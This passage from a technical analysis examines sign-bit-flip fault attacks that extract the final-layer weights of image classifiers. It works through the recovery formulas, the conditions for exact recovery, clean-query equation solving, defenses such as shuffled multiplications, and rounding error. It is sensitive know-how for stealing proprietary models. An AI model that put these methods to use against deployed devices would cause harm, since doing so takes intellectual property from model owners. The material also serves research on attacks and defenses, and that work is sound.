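| NASNet-A | 4,032 | 40,330 | 80,660 | 40,331 |
| AlexNet | 9,216 | 92,170 | 184,340 | 92,171 |
| VGG-16 | 25,088 | 250,890 | 501,780 | 250,891 |

These totals assume that every fault succeeds at the first attempt and disappears before the next run. A weight flipped in memory stays flipped, but the formula still works if the attacker compares each run with the one before it. The weights flipped earlier have the same values in both runs, so they cancel along with everything else in A and B. The total is still mn + m + 1 runs if one input covers all the features.

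Even with shared clean runs, the method needs one fault per parameter. When the attacker already knows the features, the method does not need fewer queries than a standard attack that sees only inputs and outputs. For the ResNet-50 student, 2,049 clean runs with suitably varied inputs, about a tenth of the 20,491 runs in the table, determine every difference between the classes' parameters and leave only the shift undetermined. Most of the 20,490 faults therefore recover information the attacker could have obtained without them. Breier and colleagues write in *The Weight of a Bit* that the method needs far fewer queries than a standard attack, which may be true when the standard attack has to recover a whole network.

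## The conditions that make recovery exact

The recovery formula is exact only if the attacker knows a nonzero feature, sees the probability of the targeted class, and negates one known product while everything else stays the same. Of these conditions, Theorem 2 states only that the feature is nonzero. The others come from the transfer-learning scenario or from the definition of a sign-bit flip fault. When a condition fails, the attacker usually still learns something, and in several cases a different calculation recovers the weight.

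The layer in the earlier example has features I_1 = 2 and I_2 = 0.5 and logits 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Suppose the first feature's weights for the three classes are 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2.

### The attacker knows the features

An attacker can calculate the weight w_ij from the drop in log-odds, 2 I_i w_ij, only if they know the feature I_i. In the scenario that Breier and colleagues chose, the attacker can compute the feature from the published layers. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, call that scenario restricted because only the last layer is secret.

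Other hardware attacks face the same difficulty. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a weight by measuring a microcontroller's power consumption, and succeeded every time with 263 or more measurements. They chose a weight in the first layer because it multiplies a number that the attacker supplies. In later layers, the number a weight multiplies depends on earlier parameters, so the attacker generally does not know it.

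If the developer also fine-tuned the copied layers, the student's features differ from the teacher's. If the attacker calculates a feature as I_i (1 + ε), where ε is the relative error, the formula gives w_ij / (1 + ε), or roughly w_ij (1 − ε) when the error is small. For example, if the true feature is 2 and the attacker calculates 2.1, which is 5 percent too high, a weight of 0.3 comes out as 1.2 / 4.2 = 0.286, which is 4.8 percent too low.

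Wrong preprocessing has the same effect. Breier and colleagues enlarged and normalized the images before passing them to the public layers. Depending on the network, they then either averaged each pattern detector's responses over the whole image or kept the response at each position as a separate feature. The attacker has to reproduce all these steps.

Even without knowing the features, the attacker can recover the biases exactly, because Theorem 1 does not involve the features. Each product of a weight and a feature is exactly half the drop in log-odds, and adding a class's products and bias gives its logit for that input. The classes share the same features, so the ratio of two classes' products for a feature equals the ratio of their weights. In the example, the products are 0.6 and 0.2, so the first class's weight is three times the second's. ReLU features are never negative, so the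 attacker also knows each weight's sign and lacks only one positive factor per feature. An attacker with neither features nor faults learns much less, although *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* shows that logits alone reveal how many features there are.

Repeating the calculation on a second input exposes most errors of this kind, because the two weights will differ unless the features are correct or happen to have the same relative error on both inputs.

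### The feature is not zero

When a feature is zero, flipping the sign of its product only turns 0 into −0, which a computer treats as the same number. The outputs of the two runs are then identical, and the formula becomes 0/0.

ReLU makes zeros common. *Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016) reports that 93.2 percent of the values in VGG-16's last convolutional layer were zero on average across 50,000 ImageNet photographs. VGG-16 then keeps the largest value in each two-by-two block as a feature, so a feature is zero only if all four values in its block are zero. Between 6.8 and 27.2 percent of the 25,088 features, or about 1,700 to 6,800, are therefore nonzero on average. ResNet-50 has fewer zero features because each feature is an average over 49 positions at the usual image size, and is zero only if all 49 values are.

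These shares also depend on training. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) reports that in a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the layers with the most zeros were near the middle of the network rather than at the end. In one of these layers, about 20 percent of the outputs were nonzero.

The attacker therefore needs several inputs, but not many. If each VGG-16 feature is nonzero on one image in five, independently from image to image, about 289 features would still lack a usable input after 20 images, and the expected number would fall below one after 50. Using 50 inputs instead of one adds only 49 clean runs to a total of 250,891.

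Some features are harder to activate. Hu and colleagues found 631 neurons in VGG-16 that output zero more than 90 percent of the time. An attacker who ignores such features loses some accuracy as well as exactness. When Hu and colleagues removed 24 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer and 619 of the 4,096 neurons in the next layer, accuracy fell from 68.4 to 64.1 percent, though retraining raised it above its original level.

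If a feature is zero on every possible input, no fault can reveal its weights, but those weights never affect the output, so the attacker can fill in any numbers and still have a functionally equivalent copy. The true values are also of little interest, because the training signal for a weight is proportional to its feature. If the feature is zero on all the training images, the weight keeps its random starting value, apart from any weight decay. Ito and colleagues found a similar limit in hidden layers, where their query attack recovered every neuron except the dead and almost-dead ones.

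### The output includes probabilities

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of output: the label alone, the label with its probability, the k most likely classes with their probabilities, the full list of probabilities, and the logits. The theorems require the probability of class j in both runs. The full list always includes it, but a device that rounds the probabilities introduces an error.

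A shorter list may omit it. In the example, flipping the first product lowers the first class's probability from 0.506 to 0.236 and moves it from first place to last. A device that lists the top two classes would leave it out of the faulted output. However, the second class appears in both lists, and that is enough. Its logit does not change, so the ratio r = z_2 / z~_2 equals the faulted softmax denominator divided by the clean one. The fault changes only the first class's term in that denominator, which gives

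exp(−2 I_1 w_11) = (r − 1 + z_1) / z_1

Here r is 0.307196 / 0.475485 = 0.646069 and z_1 is 0.506480. The right side is 0.301194, or exp(−1.2), so the weight is again 0.3. If the device returns only the most probable class and its probability, the attacker can choose an input for which that class is j both before and after the flip.

Short lists are a greater obstacle for an attacker who wants to know the whole output. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) considers a service that reveals only the K largest of V logits. Let τ be the smallest visible logit and Z_A the sum of the exponentials of the visible ones. Two output distributions that both fit the observation can differ by as much as

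U_K = (V − K) exp(τ) / (Z_A + (V − K) exp(τ))

measured as the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of classes. With ten classes and visible logits of 2 and 1, U_K is 0.68, so the eight hidden classes could together have a probability of anywhere from almost zero to 68 percent. This uncertainty does not affect the fault method if the targeted class's logit is visible in both runs, because the attacker needs only the change in that logit.

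Labels alone carry much less information. With ten classes, a label gives at most log2(10), or about 3.3, bits, by the bound in Biswas and colleagues. A sign flip can still help, because it can distinguish layers that differ by a shift. Lowering the first feature's weights by 0.3 in all three classes leaves every clean label unchanged but makes the first class's weight for that feature zero. Flipping the sign of that class's first product then has no effect, so the first class still wins, whereas the same flip in the original layer makes the second class win. With labels and sign flips, the attacker can at best determine the last layer up to a positive factor common to all its parameters, because doubling every weight and bias doubles every logit in clean and faulted runs alike and leaves the winning class unchanged.

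An unknown softmax temperature has a similar effect. Some networks divide their logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) explains that values above 1 make the probabilities more even, which helps when training one network on another's outputs. When T is unknown, the recovery formula returns w_ij / T and b_j / T, so with T = 2 a weight of 0.3 comes out as 0.15. More sign flips do not help, because a layer with parameters w and b at temperature T gives the same clean and faulted outputs as one with w/T and b/T at temperature 1. The copy therefore reproduces every probability, even though its parameters are all scaled by 1/T.

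### The fault leaves at least one class alone

Flipping a feature that all the classes share changes every logit, so B, the sum of the other classes' exponentials, no longer cancels. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type of accelerator in which this could easily happen. Each neuron in a layer has its own processing unit, and all the units read the same input value at the same time, so a flip on the shared connection reaches every class. *SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of attacks and defenses for neural network hardware, notes that most research concerns processors that compute one step at a time, although parallel accelerators dominate current products.

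In the example, a shared flip of the first feature changes the logits from 0.5, 0 and −0.5 to −0.7, −0.4 and 0.3. Putting the first class's two probabilities into the formula gives 0.357 instead of 0.3.

No better formula can repair this, because shared faults leave the shift symmetry intact. To see why, let I'_1 to I'_n be the feature values that the last layer reads in the faulted run. They equal the original features except that the sign of one is reversed. The faulted logit of class k is

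b_k + I'_1 w_1k + I'_2 w_2k + … + I'_n w_nk

Now add d_i to every class's weight for feature i, for each feature, and add c to every bias. The faulted logit of each class rises by

c + I'_1 d_1 + I'_2 d_2 + … + I'_n d_n

A shift changes every class's score by the same amount, which softmax removes. Two layers that differ by a shift give identical probabilities on every input, whether or not a shared feature has the wrong sign, so the attacker can't tell which layer is in the device.

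The argument holds for any values of I'_1 to I'_n, so it covers every fault in the public layers and any combination of them. For a softmax layer, recovery can be exact only if the fault is inside the last layer and affects the classes differently. A two-class network with a single sigmoid output is an exception, because each feature feeds into only one neuron.

A shared flip lets the attacker recover only the differences between the classes' weights. Flipping feature i lowers the logarithm of z_j / z_k by 2 I_i (w_ij − w_ik). For the first two classes, the logarithm falls from 0.5 to −0.3, and dividing this drop of 0.8 by 2 I_i = 4 gives 0.2, the difference between the weights 0.3 and 0.1. The attacker can get the same differences without faults, from clean runs on varied inputs. Both methods take n + 1 runs, since the attack with faults needs one shared flip per feature plus one clean run.

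The attacker can only guess the rest. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) faces the same ambiguity in estimating logits from probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit plus a constant that varies by image, so the method subtracts the average log probability for each image to make the estimated logits sum to zero. The same guess would turn weights of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 into 0.233, 0.033 and −0.267.

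A fault that hits several neurons but not all of them is much more useful. Suppose the flip reverses the sign of the first product for the first two classes but does not affect the third. The logits become −0.7, −0.4 and −0.5. The attacker compares each affected class with the third and finds that ln(z_1 / z_3) falls from 1.0 to −0.2 and ln(z_2 / z_3) from 0.5 to 0.1. Dividing these drops of 1.2 and 0.4 by 4 gives the exact weights, 0.3 and 0.1, so one faulted run reveals two weights. The fault therefore does not have to be limited to a single neuron, as long as the attacker knows of one class that it did not affect.

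### The attacker knows what changed

An attacker can tell from the output which class a fault has hit, at least when there are three or more classes, because the probabilities of the other classes all grow or shrink by the same factor while the affected class's probability moves in the opposite direction. The attacker cannot tell from the output which of that class's products changed sign. If the fault hits the second product in the example, −0.2, and the attacker believes it hit the first, the formula gives −0.4 / 4 = −0.1 instead of 0.3.

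A device can create this confusion on purpose by putting each layer's multiplications in a new random order before every run, as Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) do in *Make Shuffling Great Again*. They designed the method against attackers who measure power consumption, but it also prevents an attacker from aiming a fault at a chosen product. Compared with an earlier, less secure form of shuffling, it added 4 percent to the running time for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49 percent for one of 1,000.

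In principle the attacker can undo the shuffling by comparing two inputs. On the input with features 2 and 0.5, repeated faults reveal the products 0.6 and −0.2 in an unknown order, so the first weight is 0.3 or −0.1 and the second is 1.2 or −0.4. Suppose another input has features 1 and 2 and gives products of 0.3 and −0.8. From this input, the first weight could be 0.3 or −0.8, and the second 0.15 or −0.4. Only 0.3 and −0.4 fit both inputs. This method needs more faults, since each one hits a product at random. For one class of the ResNet-50 student, seeing all 2,048 products on one input would take about 16,800 faulted runs on average. With so many candidates, rounding errors would also make false matches more likely.

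The proof also requires that the two runs differ only in the flipped value, since otherwise A and B do not cancel. Hector and colleagues tested a defense that makes runs differ in other ways. In a small image network, they multiplied groups of intermediate values by new random factors between 0.9 and 1 in each run. Accuracy fell only from 79.4 to 79.3 percent, but two runs on the same input were unlikely to give the same scores.

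Averaging weakens this protection. When Hector and colleagues averaged two runs per input, two sets of scores differed by an average of 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 127, and the gap fell to 0.3 when they averaged 1,000 runs. They were defending against a different fault attack, but the same reasoning applies to sign flips. If random factors multiply the features, the attacker can average the log-odds over many clean runs and many faulted runs, then subtract one average from the other. The random parts of A and B cancel on average, and the formula gives the weight times the average factor. If the average factor is 0.95, a weight of 0.3 comes out near 0.285, and the attacker has to know that factor to correct the result. The remaining random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so it never reaches zero.

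### The flip negates the value

Negation is not the only change that reveals a weight. Suppose a fault replaces the weight w with some other value f(w). The log-odds then fall by

I_i × (w − f(w))

The attacker can recover the weight from the drop if w − f(w) is different for every possible weight. Negation meets this condition because the difference is 2w. A fault that makes the processor skip the product also meets it. Skipping the product effectively replaces the weight with zero, so the difference is w, and the attacker divides the drop by I_i instead of 2 I_i. An attacker who mistakes this fault for a sign flip gets half the true weight.

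Overwriting the weight with a known constant would also work in principle, since the difference would still identify w, but the constant must not be too extreme. The electromagnetic pulses in *The Weight of a Bit* often overwrote whole bytes, and Breier and colleagues found that many of the corrupted bytes held 11111110 or 11111111. Writing 11111110 into the top byte of a 32-bit float produces a negative number with a magnitude above 10^37. If the feature is positive and of ordinary size, the class's probability then drops to zero and the difference can't be measured.

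Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit two's complement integer does not allow exact recovery, because it always changes the integer by 128 steps. The change is downward if the integer was zero or positive and upward if it was negative, so 37 becomes −91 and −37 becomes 91. If each step is worth 0.01, the stored integer 37 stands for a weight of 0.37, but the formula gives half of 128 steps, or 0.64. It also gives 0.64 for a weight of 0.05, and −0.64 for every negative weight. The attacker learns the weight's sign and, from the size of the change, the value of one step, but nothing about the weight's magnitude.

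Whether the top bit of a stored weight gives its sign depends on the type of quantization. Some schemes add an offset, called the zero-point, before storing the integer. The top bit then shows whether the weight is above or below a threshold other than zero.

Flipping the top bit of the product instead of the weight doesn't help. The accelerator that Brosch and colleagues studied multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps the running sums in 32-bit registers. Flipping the top bit of a 32-bit integer changes it by about 2.1 billion, while a product of two 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384. A change that large would usually push the probability to zero or one.

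An attacker can recover the weight exactly by flipping each of its eight bits in a separate run. Flipping one of the seven lower bits raises the integer if the bit was 0 and lowers it if the bit was 1. Flipping the top bit has the opposite effect. For example, 37 is 00100101 in binary, so flipping the three 1s lowers it by 32, 4 and 1, while flipping the 0s among the lower bits raises it by 64, 16, 8 and 2. The attacker needs only the direction of each change to determine the bits, provided that each change is large enough to show in the output. This method requires eight faults per weight instead of one.

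### The fault inverts both zeros and ones

A sign-bit flip turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Hector and colleagues contrast such flips with faults whose effect depends on the stored data. A bit-set fault turns 0 into 1 but leaves a 1 unchanged, and a bit-reset fault does the opposite. Their attack uses bit-set faults to read individual bits of 8-bit weights.

Setting the sign bit of a floating-point weight to 1 negates a positive weight but has no effect on a negative one, whose sign bit is already 1. In the example, 0.3 becomes −0.3 and the formula recovers it exactly. The first class's other weight, −0.4, doesn't change, so the clean and faulted outputs are equal and the formula wrongly gives zero. An attacker who knows the fault model can conclude only that the weight is negative or zero. A bit-reset fault, which sets the sign bit to 0, recovers only the negative weights, so an attacker who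 could cause both kinds of fault would recover every weight.

The attacker can also target the features. Nonzero ReLU features are positive, so their sign bit is 0 and a bit-set fault always negates them. If the fault hits a feature as one neuron multiplies it by a weight, the product changes sign whatever the sign of the weight, so the original formula works for every weight.

If only the weights' signs can be flipped, runs without flips can still recover most of the missing weights. These runs give the differences between the classes' weights for each feature, so one exactly recovered positive weight determines all the others for that feature, including the negative ones. This fails only for features whose weights are negative or zero in every class. If positive and negative weights were equally likely and independent, about one feature in 1,024 would fail in a ten-class network, or about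 two of the 2,048 features in the ResNet-50 student.

| Premise | How it can fail | What the attacker can still recover |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the features | Fine-tuned layers or different preprocessing | Biases, products and logits exactly; each feature's weights up to a common factor |
| The feature is not zero | ReLU gives zero on this input | The weight, from another input |
| | The feature is zero on every input | Nothing, but the weight never affects the output |
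| The output includes probabilities | Only the top k classes | The weight, if the right classes appear in the lists |
| | Only the label | At best, all parameters up to one common factor |
| | Unknown temperature T | All parameters divided by T |
| The fault hits one neuron | It hits some neurons but not all | The weights of all the affected classes |
| | It hits a feature shared by all classes | Only differences between the classes' weights |
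| The attacker knows which value changed | Shuffled multiplications | The product; the weight after many more faults |
| The two runs otherwise agree | Random scaling in each run | An estimate that improves with averaging |
| The flip negates the value | Top-bit flip in two's complement | The sign and the step size; the whole integer with eight flips |
| The fault does not depend on the data | Bit-set fault on the weight | Positive weights exactly; for the rest, only that they are not positive |

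## How much can be learned without any fault

Clean runs alone determine nine-tenths of the parameters in the last layer of the ResNet-50 student, and a copy built from them gives the same probabilities as the original on every input. An attacker needs faults only for the remaining 2,049 parameters, which clean runs cannot determine because of the shift symmetry. Each of these takes one fault, so an attacker who uses clean runs first needs a tenth of the faults that Breier and colleagues count.

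### Solving for the layer from clean runs

As shown earlier, each clean run gives a linear equation in the differences between two classes' parameters. There are n + 1 such differences, so the attacker needs n + 1 runs that give independent equations. The same runs work for every pair of classes, because each run returns all m probabilities.

The three-class layer from the earlier examples shows the procedure. Suppose its full set of parameters is:

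| Class | Weight of feature 1 | Weight of feature 2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The attacker runs three inputs, whose features are (2, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The outputs give values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for ln(z_1 / z_2). Only feature 1 changes from the first input to the second. It falls by 1 and the logarithm falls by 0.2, so the difference between the two classes' weights for that feature is 0.2. Only feature 2 changes from the first input to the third. It rises by 0.5 and the logarithm falls by 0.3, so the weight difference is −0.6. The bias difference is then 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. For classes 1 and 3, the same three runs give weight differences of 0.5 and −1.0 and a bias difference of 0.5.

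To build a copy, the attacker sets all the parameters of class 1 to zero. Class 2 then has weights −0.2 and 0.6 and a bias of −0.4, and class 3 has weights −0.5 and 1.0 and a bias of −0.5. On the first input, the copy's logits are 0, −0.5 and −1, and the original's are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Both sets of logits give probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. For any given input, the copy's logits all differ from the original's by the same amount, so the copy is functionally equivalent.

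Equation solving of this kind is older than the fault attack. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used it on single-layer classifiers where the attacker supplies the features directly. For two-class models with d features, d + 1 queries were enough. The attack took 41 queries on average, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than 10^−9. For softmax models with c classes, c(d + 1) queries gave copies that chose the same class as the originals on every tested input, with probability differences below 10^−7. The researchers also trained a digit classifier on Amazon's prediction service and copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

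Tramèr and colleagues treated the softmax equations as a nonlinear system with no analytic solution and solved it by numerical optimization. Taking logarithms of probability ratios makes the system linear and reduces the number of queries by a factor of c, the number of classes. Their largest softmax model had 64 features and ten classes, so 65 queries would have been enough instead of 650.

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) developed the linear method for almost the same scenario as *SNIFF*, but with text instead of images. The target models combine a public language network with a private softmax layer. When the public layers were frozen, 769 queries extracted the last layer of a sentiment classifier with 768 features, and the copy agreed with the original on every tested input. A three-class task took about twice as many queries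 as features. Using the minimum number of queries can give unstable results in finite-precision arithmetic, so the method normally collects extra queries and finds the best fit. The queries can be ordinary sentences, which makes the attack hard to distinguish from normal use.

Like the fault attack, this method depends on knowing the features. After the public layers were fine-tuned, agreement on the sentiment task fell to 83 percent, even with 1,821 queries. Fine-tuning also raised the target's accuracy from 75 to 91 percent, so developers have a reason to do it anyway.

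### The fewest faults that complete the layer

Once the differences between classes are known, one class's parameters determine all the others. The attacker can therefore recover every parameter with n + 1 faults, by flipping the sign of each product in class 1 in turn and then the sign of its bias. In the example, three faults give class 1's parameters as 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1. Subtracting the differences of 0.2, −0.6 and 0.4 gives the exact parameters of class 2, which are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The flips can also be spread across classes, as long as there is one for each feature and one for a bias.

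The attacker needs at least one flip for each of the n features and one for the biases. If the attacker never flips a product involving feature i, shifting that feature's weights by the same amount in every class changes no output in any run, clean or faulted, so the shift remains unknown. The same is true of the biases if the attacker never flips any of them.

Flipping the sign of a neuron's finished sum does not reduce the number of faults needed either. Each such fault reveals the logit on one input, which gives one linear equation in that class's n + 1 parameters, so the attacker would need n + 1 faults on different inputs.

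However, one run can include flips in several neurons, because Breier and colleagues assume at most one fault per neuron's computation. With ten classes, the attacker can flip one product in each of nine neurons, choosing a different feature each time, and compare each affected class with the tenth. Each run then reveals nine weights, so 228 faulted runs cover all 2,049 numbers.

| Method for the ResNet-50 student | Clean runs | Faulted runs | Flips | What the attacker recovers |
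|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs only | 2,049 | 0 | 0 | a functionally equivalent layer |
| Published count | 20,490 | 20,490 | 20,490 | every parameter |
| Published faults, one shared clean run | 1 | 20,490 | 20,490 | every parameter |
| Clean runs, then one flip per run | 2,049 | 2,049 | 2,049 | every parameter |
| Clean runs, then up to nine flips per run | 2,049 | 228 | 2,049 | every parameter |

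The 2,277 runs in the last row are the fewest that can determine the layer through equations of this kind. Each run gives nine independent equations, and the layer has 20,490 unknowns.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and an attacker who cannot change the computation in any other way. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, describe an exception. Some language-model services let users add a chosen number to the logit of any token, the unit of text such models produce, before the service picks the highest. Suppose two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs give the same probabilities. The user adds 2 to the first logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second, so in exact arithmetic the second token wins with either pair. But 32-bit floats are spaced twice as far apart above 32 as below it. With the first pair, rounding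 erases the second token's tiny lead and the tie can go to the first token, while with the second pair the lead survives.

Under stated assumptions about the arithmetic and the range of the logits, an attacker can recover a pair of logits exactly with at most 52 such queries. An attacker who also knew the features could repeat this on n + 1 suitable inputs and solve for the shift without any fault. The image classifiers in *SNIFF* do not offer users this kind of control.

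### What the shift numbers record

The missing number for a feature can be expressed as the sum of its weights over all classes. If S_i is that sum, then

w_ij = (S_i + the sum over all classes k of (w_ij − w_ik)) / m

In the example, the first feature's weights add up to 0.2. Its class 1 weight exceeds its class 2 weight by 0.2 and its class 3 weight by 0.5, so the class 1 weight is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.3.

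Training has little effect on these sums. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy, which for one training example is −ln z_t, where t is the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the logit y_j is z_j − 1 for the correct class and z_j for every other class. The probabilities add up to 1, so these derivatives add up to zero. The derivative with respect to the weight w_ij is I_i times the derivative with respect to y_j, so the weight derivatives for each input i also add up to zero over the classes.

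If class 2 is correct for the first input of the example, the derivatives for the first feature's weights are 1.013, −1.386 and 0.373. Gradient descent multiplies each derivative by a fixed learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change from 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 to 0.199, 0.239 and −0.237, but their sum is still 0.2.

The sum stays the same for training steps of any size, not only for infinitely small ones. It also stays the same with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, prove both points for the output layer of language models. Under plain gradient descent, the sums therefore depend only on the random initial values, not on the training data. When biases start at zero, as they usually do, their sum stays at zero, and the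 attacker knows it without needing a fault.

With weight decay, each step multiplies a sum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay constant. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the sum halves about every 13,900 steps. Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16 on small photographs and found that the sums in its last layer followed the predicted exponential curves almost perfectly.

Adam, the most widely used training method for language models, does change the sums. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so the steps no longer cancel. In the first step of training, every weight moves by the full learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In the example, two weights would fall and one would rise, so the sum would fall by one learning rate. In the smaller language models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with Adam,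 the average of the output weight vectors grew to between 63 and 82 percent of the vectors' typical length. With a modified Adam whose steps do cancel, it stayed at 3 percent or less.

They trace the drift to differences in how often each token occurs, so under Adam the shift carries some information about the training data. The drift may be weaker in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images.

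An attacker without faults can also guess that each sum is zero. Under one common initialization scheme, the starting weights of the ResNet-50 student's last layer have a standard deviation of √(2/(n + m)), or 0.031, and their average over ten classes has one of about 0.01. Guessing zero would therefore give each weight an error of about 0.01 after plain gradient descent, and a smaller error after long training with weight decay.

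### Uses for an exact copy

Breier and colleagues argue that exact parameters matter to someone who wants to test a network against many adversarial examples but cannot run them all on the original. This is a good reason to want more than task accuracy, but a functionally equivalent copy would serve this purpose as well as an exact one. It has the same boundaries between classes and the same gradients with respect to the input, so an attack designed on it works equally well on the original.

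Small errors in the copy make an attack only slightly less effective. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, Yao (2026) studies attackers who edit an image so that a detector accepts it as, for example, a real photograph. If the copy's score is within ε of the detector's on all permitted edits, an attack that finds the best edits for the copy achieves an average score on the detector within 2ε of the best possible. Yao also proves that clean queries exactly recover a softmax layer over public features if one class's weights are fixed at zero. In experiments on such a detector, attacks designed on the recovered layer were nearly as successful as attacks with full access.

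The exact values matter when someone changes the network or reads its internal values. Flipping the sign of a product has a different effect in two layers that differ by a shift, so predicting how a device responds to faults requires the true parameters. Rounding the weights to 8-bit integers can also affect the two layers differently. Some methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs use the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which changes when the same amount is added to every logit.

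The weight sums are perhaps most useful as evidence of where a network came from. Two developers who train the same kind of layer on the same data may end up with similar differences between classes, but their weight sums will be unrelated if they started from different random numbers and trained by gradient descent. For 2,048 unrelated sums, a correlation above 0.07 would be very unlikely. Weight decay shrinks all the sums by the same factor, so it preserves the correlation, at least until the sums are so small that rounding errors obscure it. A network's owner who suspects that a locked device contains a stolen copy could use sign flips to read the sums and compare them with the original's.

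A match would not prove copying, because both developers could have started from the same published random seed. A copied model might also not match, because a thief can erase the match by adding arbitrary shifts, which leave the output unchanged, and a copy made from clean queries never contained the original sums.

### Whether the fault attack needs fewer queries

For a last layer with known features, *SNIFF* needs more queries than a standard black-box approach, not "far fewer", as *The Weight of a Bit* by Breier and colleagues claims. The published *SNIFF* count for the ResNet-50 student is 40,980 runs, 20 times the number of fault-free runs that give a functionally equivalent copy. Even the less efficient black-box method of Tramèr and colleagues, at one query per parameter, takes half as many runs as *SNIFF*.

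The claim holds better against attacks that train a copy on the original model's outputs. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compare their method with one such attack, which used 67,349 queries on the sentiment task. The published count for the fault attack is 3,076 runs for a classifier with 768 features and two classes. But the training attack does not require knowing the features, and 769 clean queries are enough for an attacker who does know them.

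Faults do reduce the number of inputs needed to recover the whole layer, from n + 1 with independent features to one, provided all its features are nonzero. This could matter for a device that takes its input from a built-in sensor, where the attacker may find it easier to repeat one input than to supply thousands of different ones.

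## Rounding error and the limits of precision

The recovery formula returns the true weight only if every number in it is exact. A real device rounds its features, products, sums and probabilities, so the recovered weight has some error. The size of this error depends mostly on the number format. In the 64-bit simulations of 2020, it never exceeded about 10^−13, but the small devices the attack targets usually compute with fewer bits, which can make the error large.

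### The 2020 experiments

Breier and colleagues tested the method on eleven public ImageNet networks, each with a new ten-neuron last layer trained on CIFAR-10. They simulated the sign flips in software, applied the formula to the clean and faulted outputs, and compared the results with the true parameters. They mainly used Keras, a deep-learning library that offers number formats from 16 to 64 bits. It normally uses 32 bits, as the examples in TensorFlow's *tf.keras.backend.set_floatx* show, but Breier and colleagues set it to 64 to get the most precise results.

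The error in the biases was about 10^−14 for every network. The error in the weights was the same for eight networks and ten times larger for the other three.

| Network | Features | Weight error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 1,024 | 10^−14 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 1,536 | 10^−14 |
| DenseNet-201 | 1,920 | 10^−14 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 10^−14 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 2,048 | 10^−14 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2,048 | 10^−14 |
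| Xception | 2,048 | 10^−14 |
| Inception V3 | 2,048 | 10^−13 |
| NASNet-A | 4,032 | 10^−14 |
| AlexNet | 9,216 | 10^−13 |
| VGG-16 | 25,088 | 10^−13 |

A working copy needs far less precision than this. One with parameters correct to two decimals matched the original's test accuracy. Rounding a weight to two decimals changes it by at most 0.005, and typically by about 0.003. These changes mostly cancel when summed over the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 student, so if the features have a typical size of 0.5, each logit moves by only roughly 0.07. The copy then gives a different answer only when the two leading classes are almost tied.

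### The claimed gain over earlier attacks

In 2020 Breier and colleagues described their result as six orders of magnitude better than the best earlier attack. Their comparison includes three attacks with a measured weight error.

| What the attacker uses | What the attack recovers | Reported weight error |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic emissions from the chip | A whole network | 2.5 × 10^−3 |
| Queries that return logits | Both layers of a network with one hidden layer | 9 × 10^−7 |
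| Sign flips and probabilities | A last layer whose inputs are known | 10^−13 |

The arithmetic is right, but the attacks solve different problems. The query attack starts without any weights. It finds the first layer by measuring how the slope of the output changes between nearby inputs, which means subtracting almost equal numbers and dividing by a small step, and both operations magnify rounding errors. It then has to solve for the second layer using its own imperfect copy of the first. The fault attack gets the earlier layers for free. (The published table gives its target as a two-layer network, although the experiments recovered a single layer.)

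The error figures also measure different things, since 9 × 10^−7 is an average over the first layer's weights and 10^−13 is an upper limit. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) reports the largest error in any weight, which was about 0.3 for the same earlier attack and below 10^−8 for the paper's own query attack.

A fairer test would compare the fault attack with the clean-run equations from the previous section, on the same layer and in the same 64-bit arithmetic. The 2020 comparison does not include one. The fault attack would probably be more precise because it can change a feature by a larger amount. If a feature is 2 on one clean input and 2.001 on another, the attacker finds a weight difference by dividing the change in the outputs by 0.001, which multiplies any rounding error by a thousand. A sign flip has the same effect on one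 neuron as changing the feature from 2 to −2, which no clean input can do after a ReLU, so the attacker divides by 4 instead. With thousands of features that tend to rise and fall together, the equations can magnify errors greatly, though extra queries reduce the problem. The fault attack finds each weight from its own pair of runs, so an error in one does not spread to the others.

### From output errors to weight errors

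Write L for the log-odds ln(z/(1 − z)). The weight is then the drop in log-odds divided by twice the feature:

w = (L − L~) / (2I)

A small error dz in a probability changes its log-odds by about dz multiplied by the slope of L, which is 1/(z(1 − z)). Errors in the two outputs therefore change the weight by about

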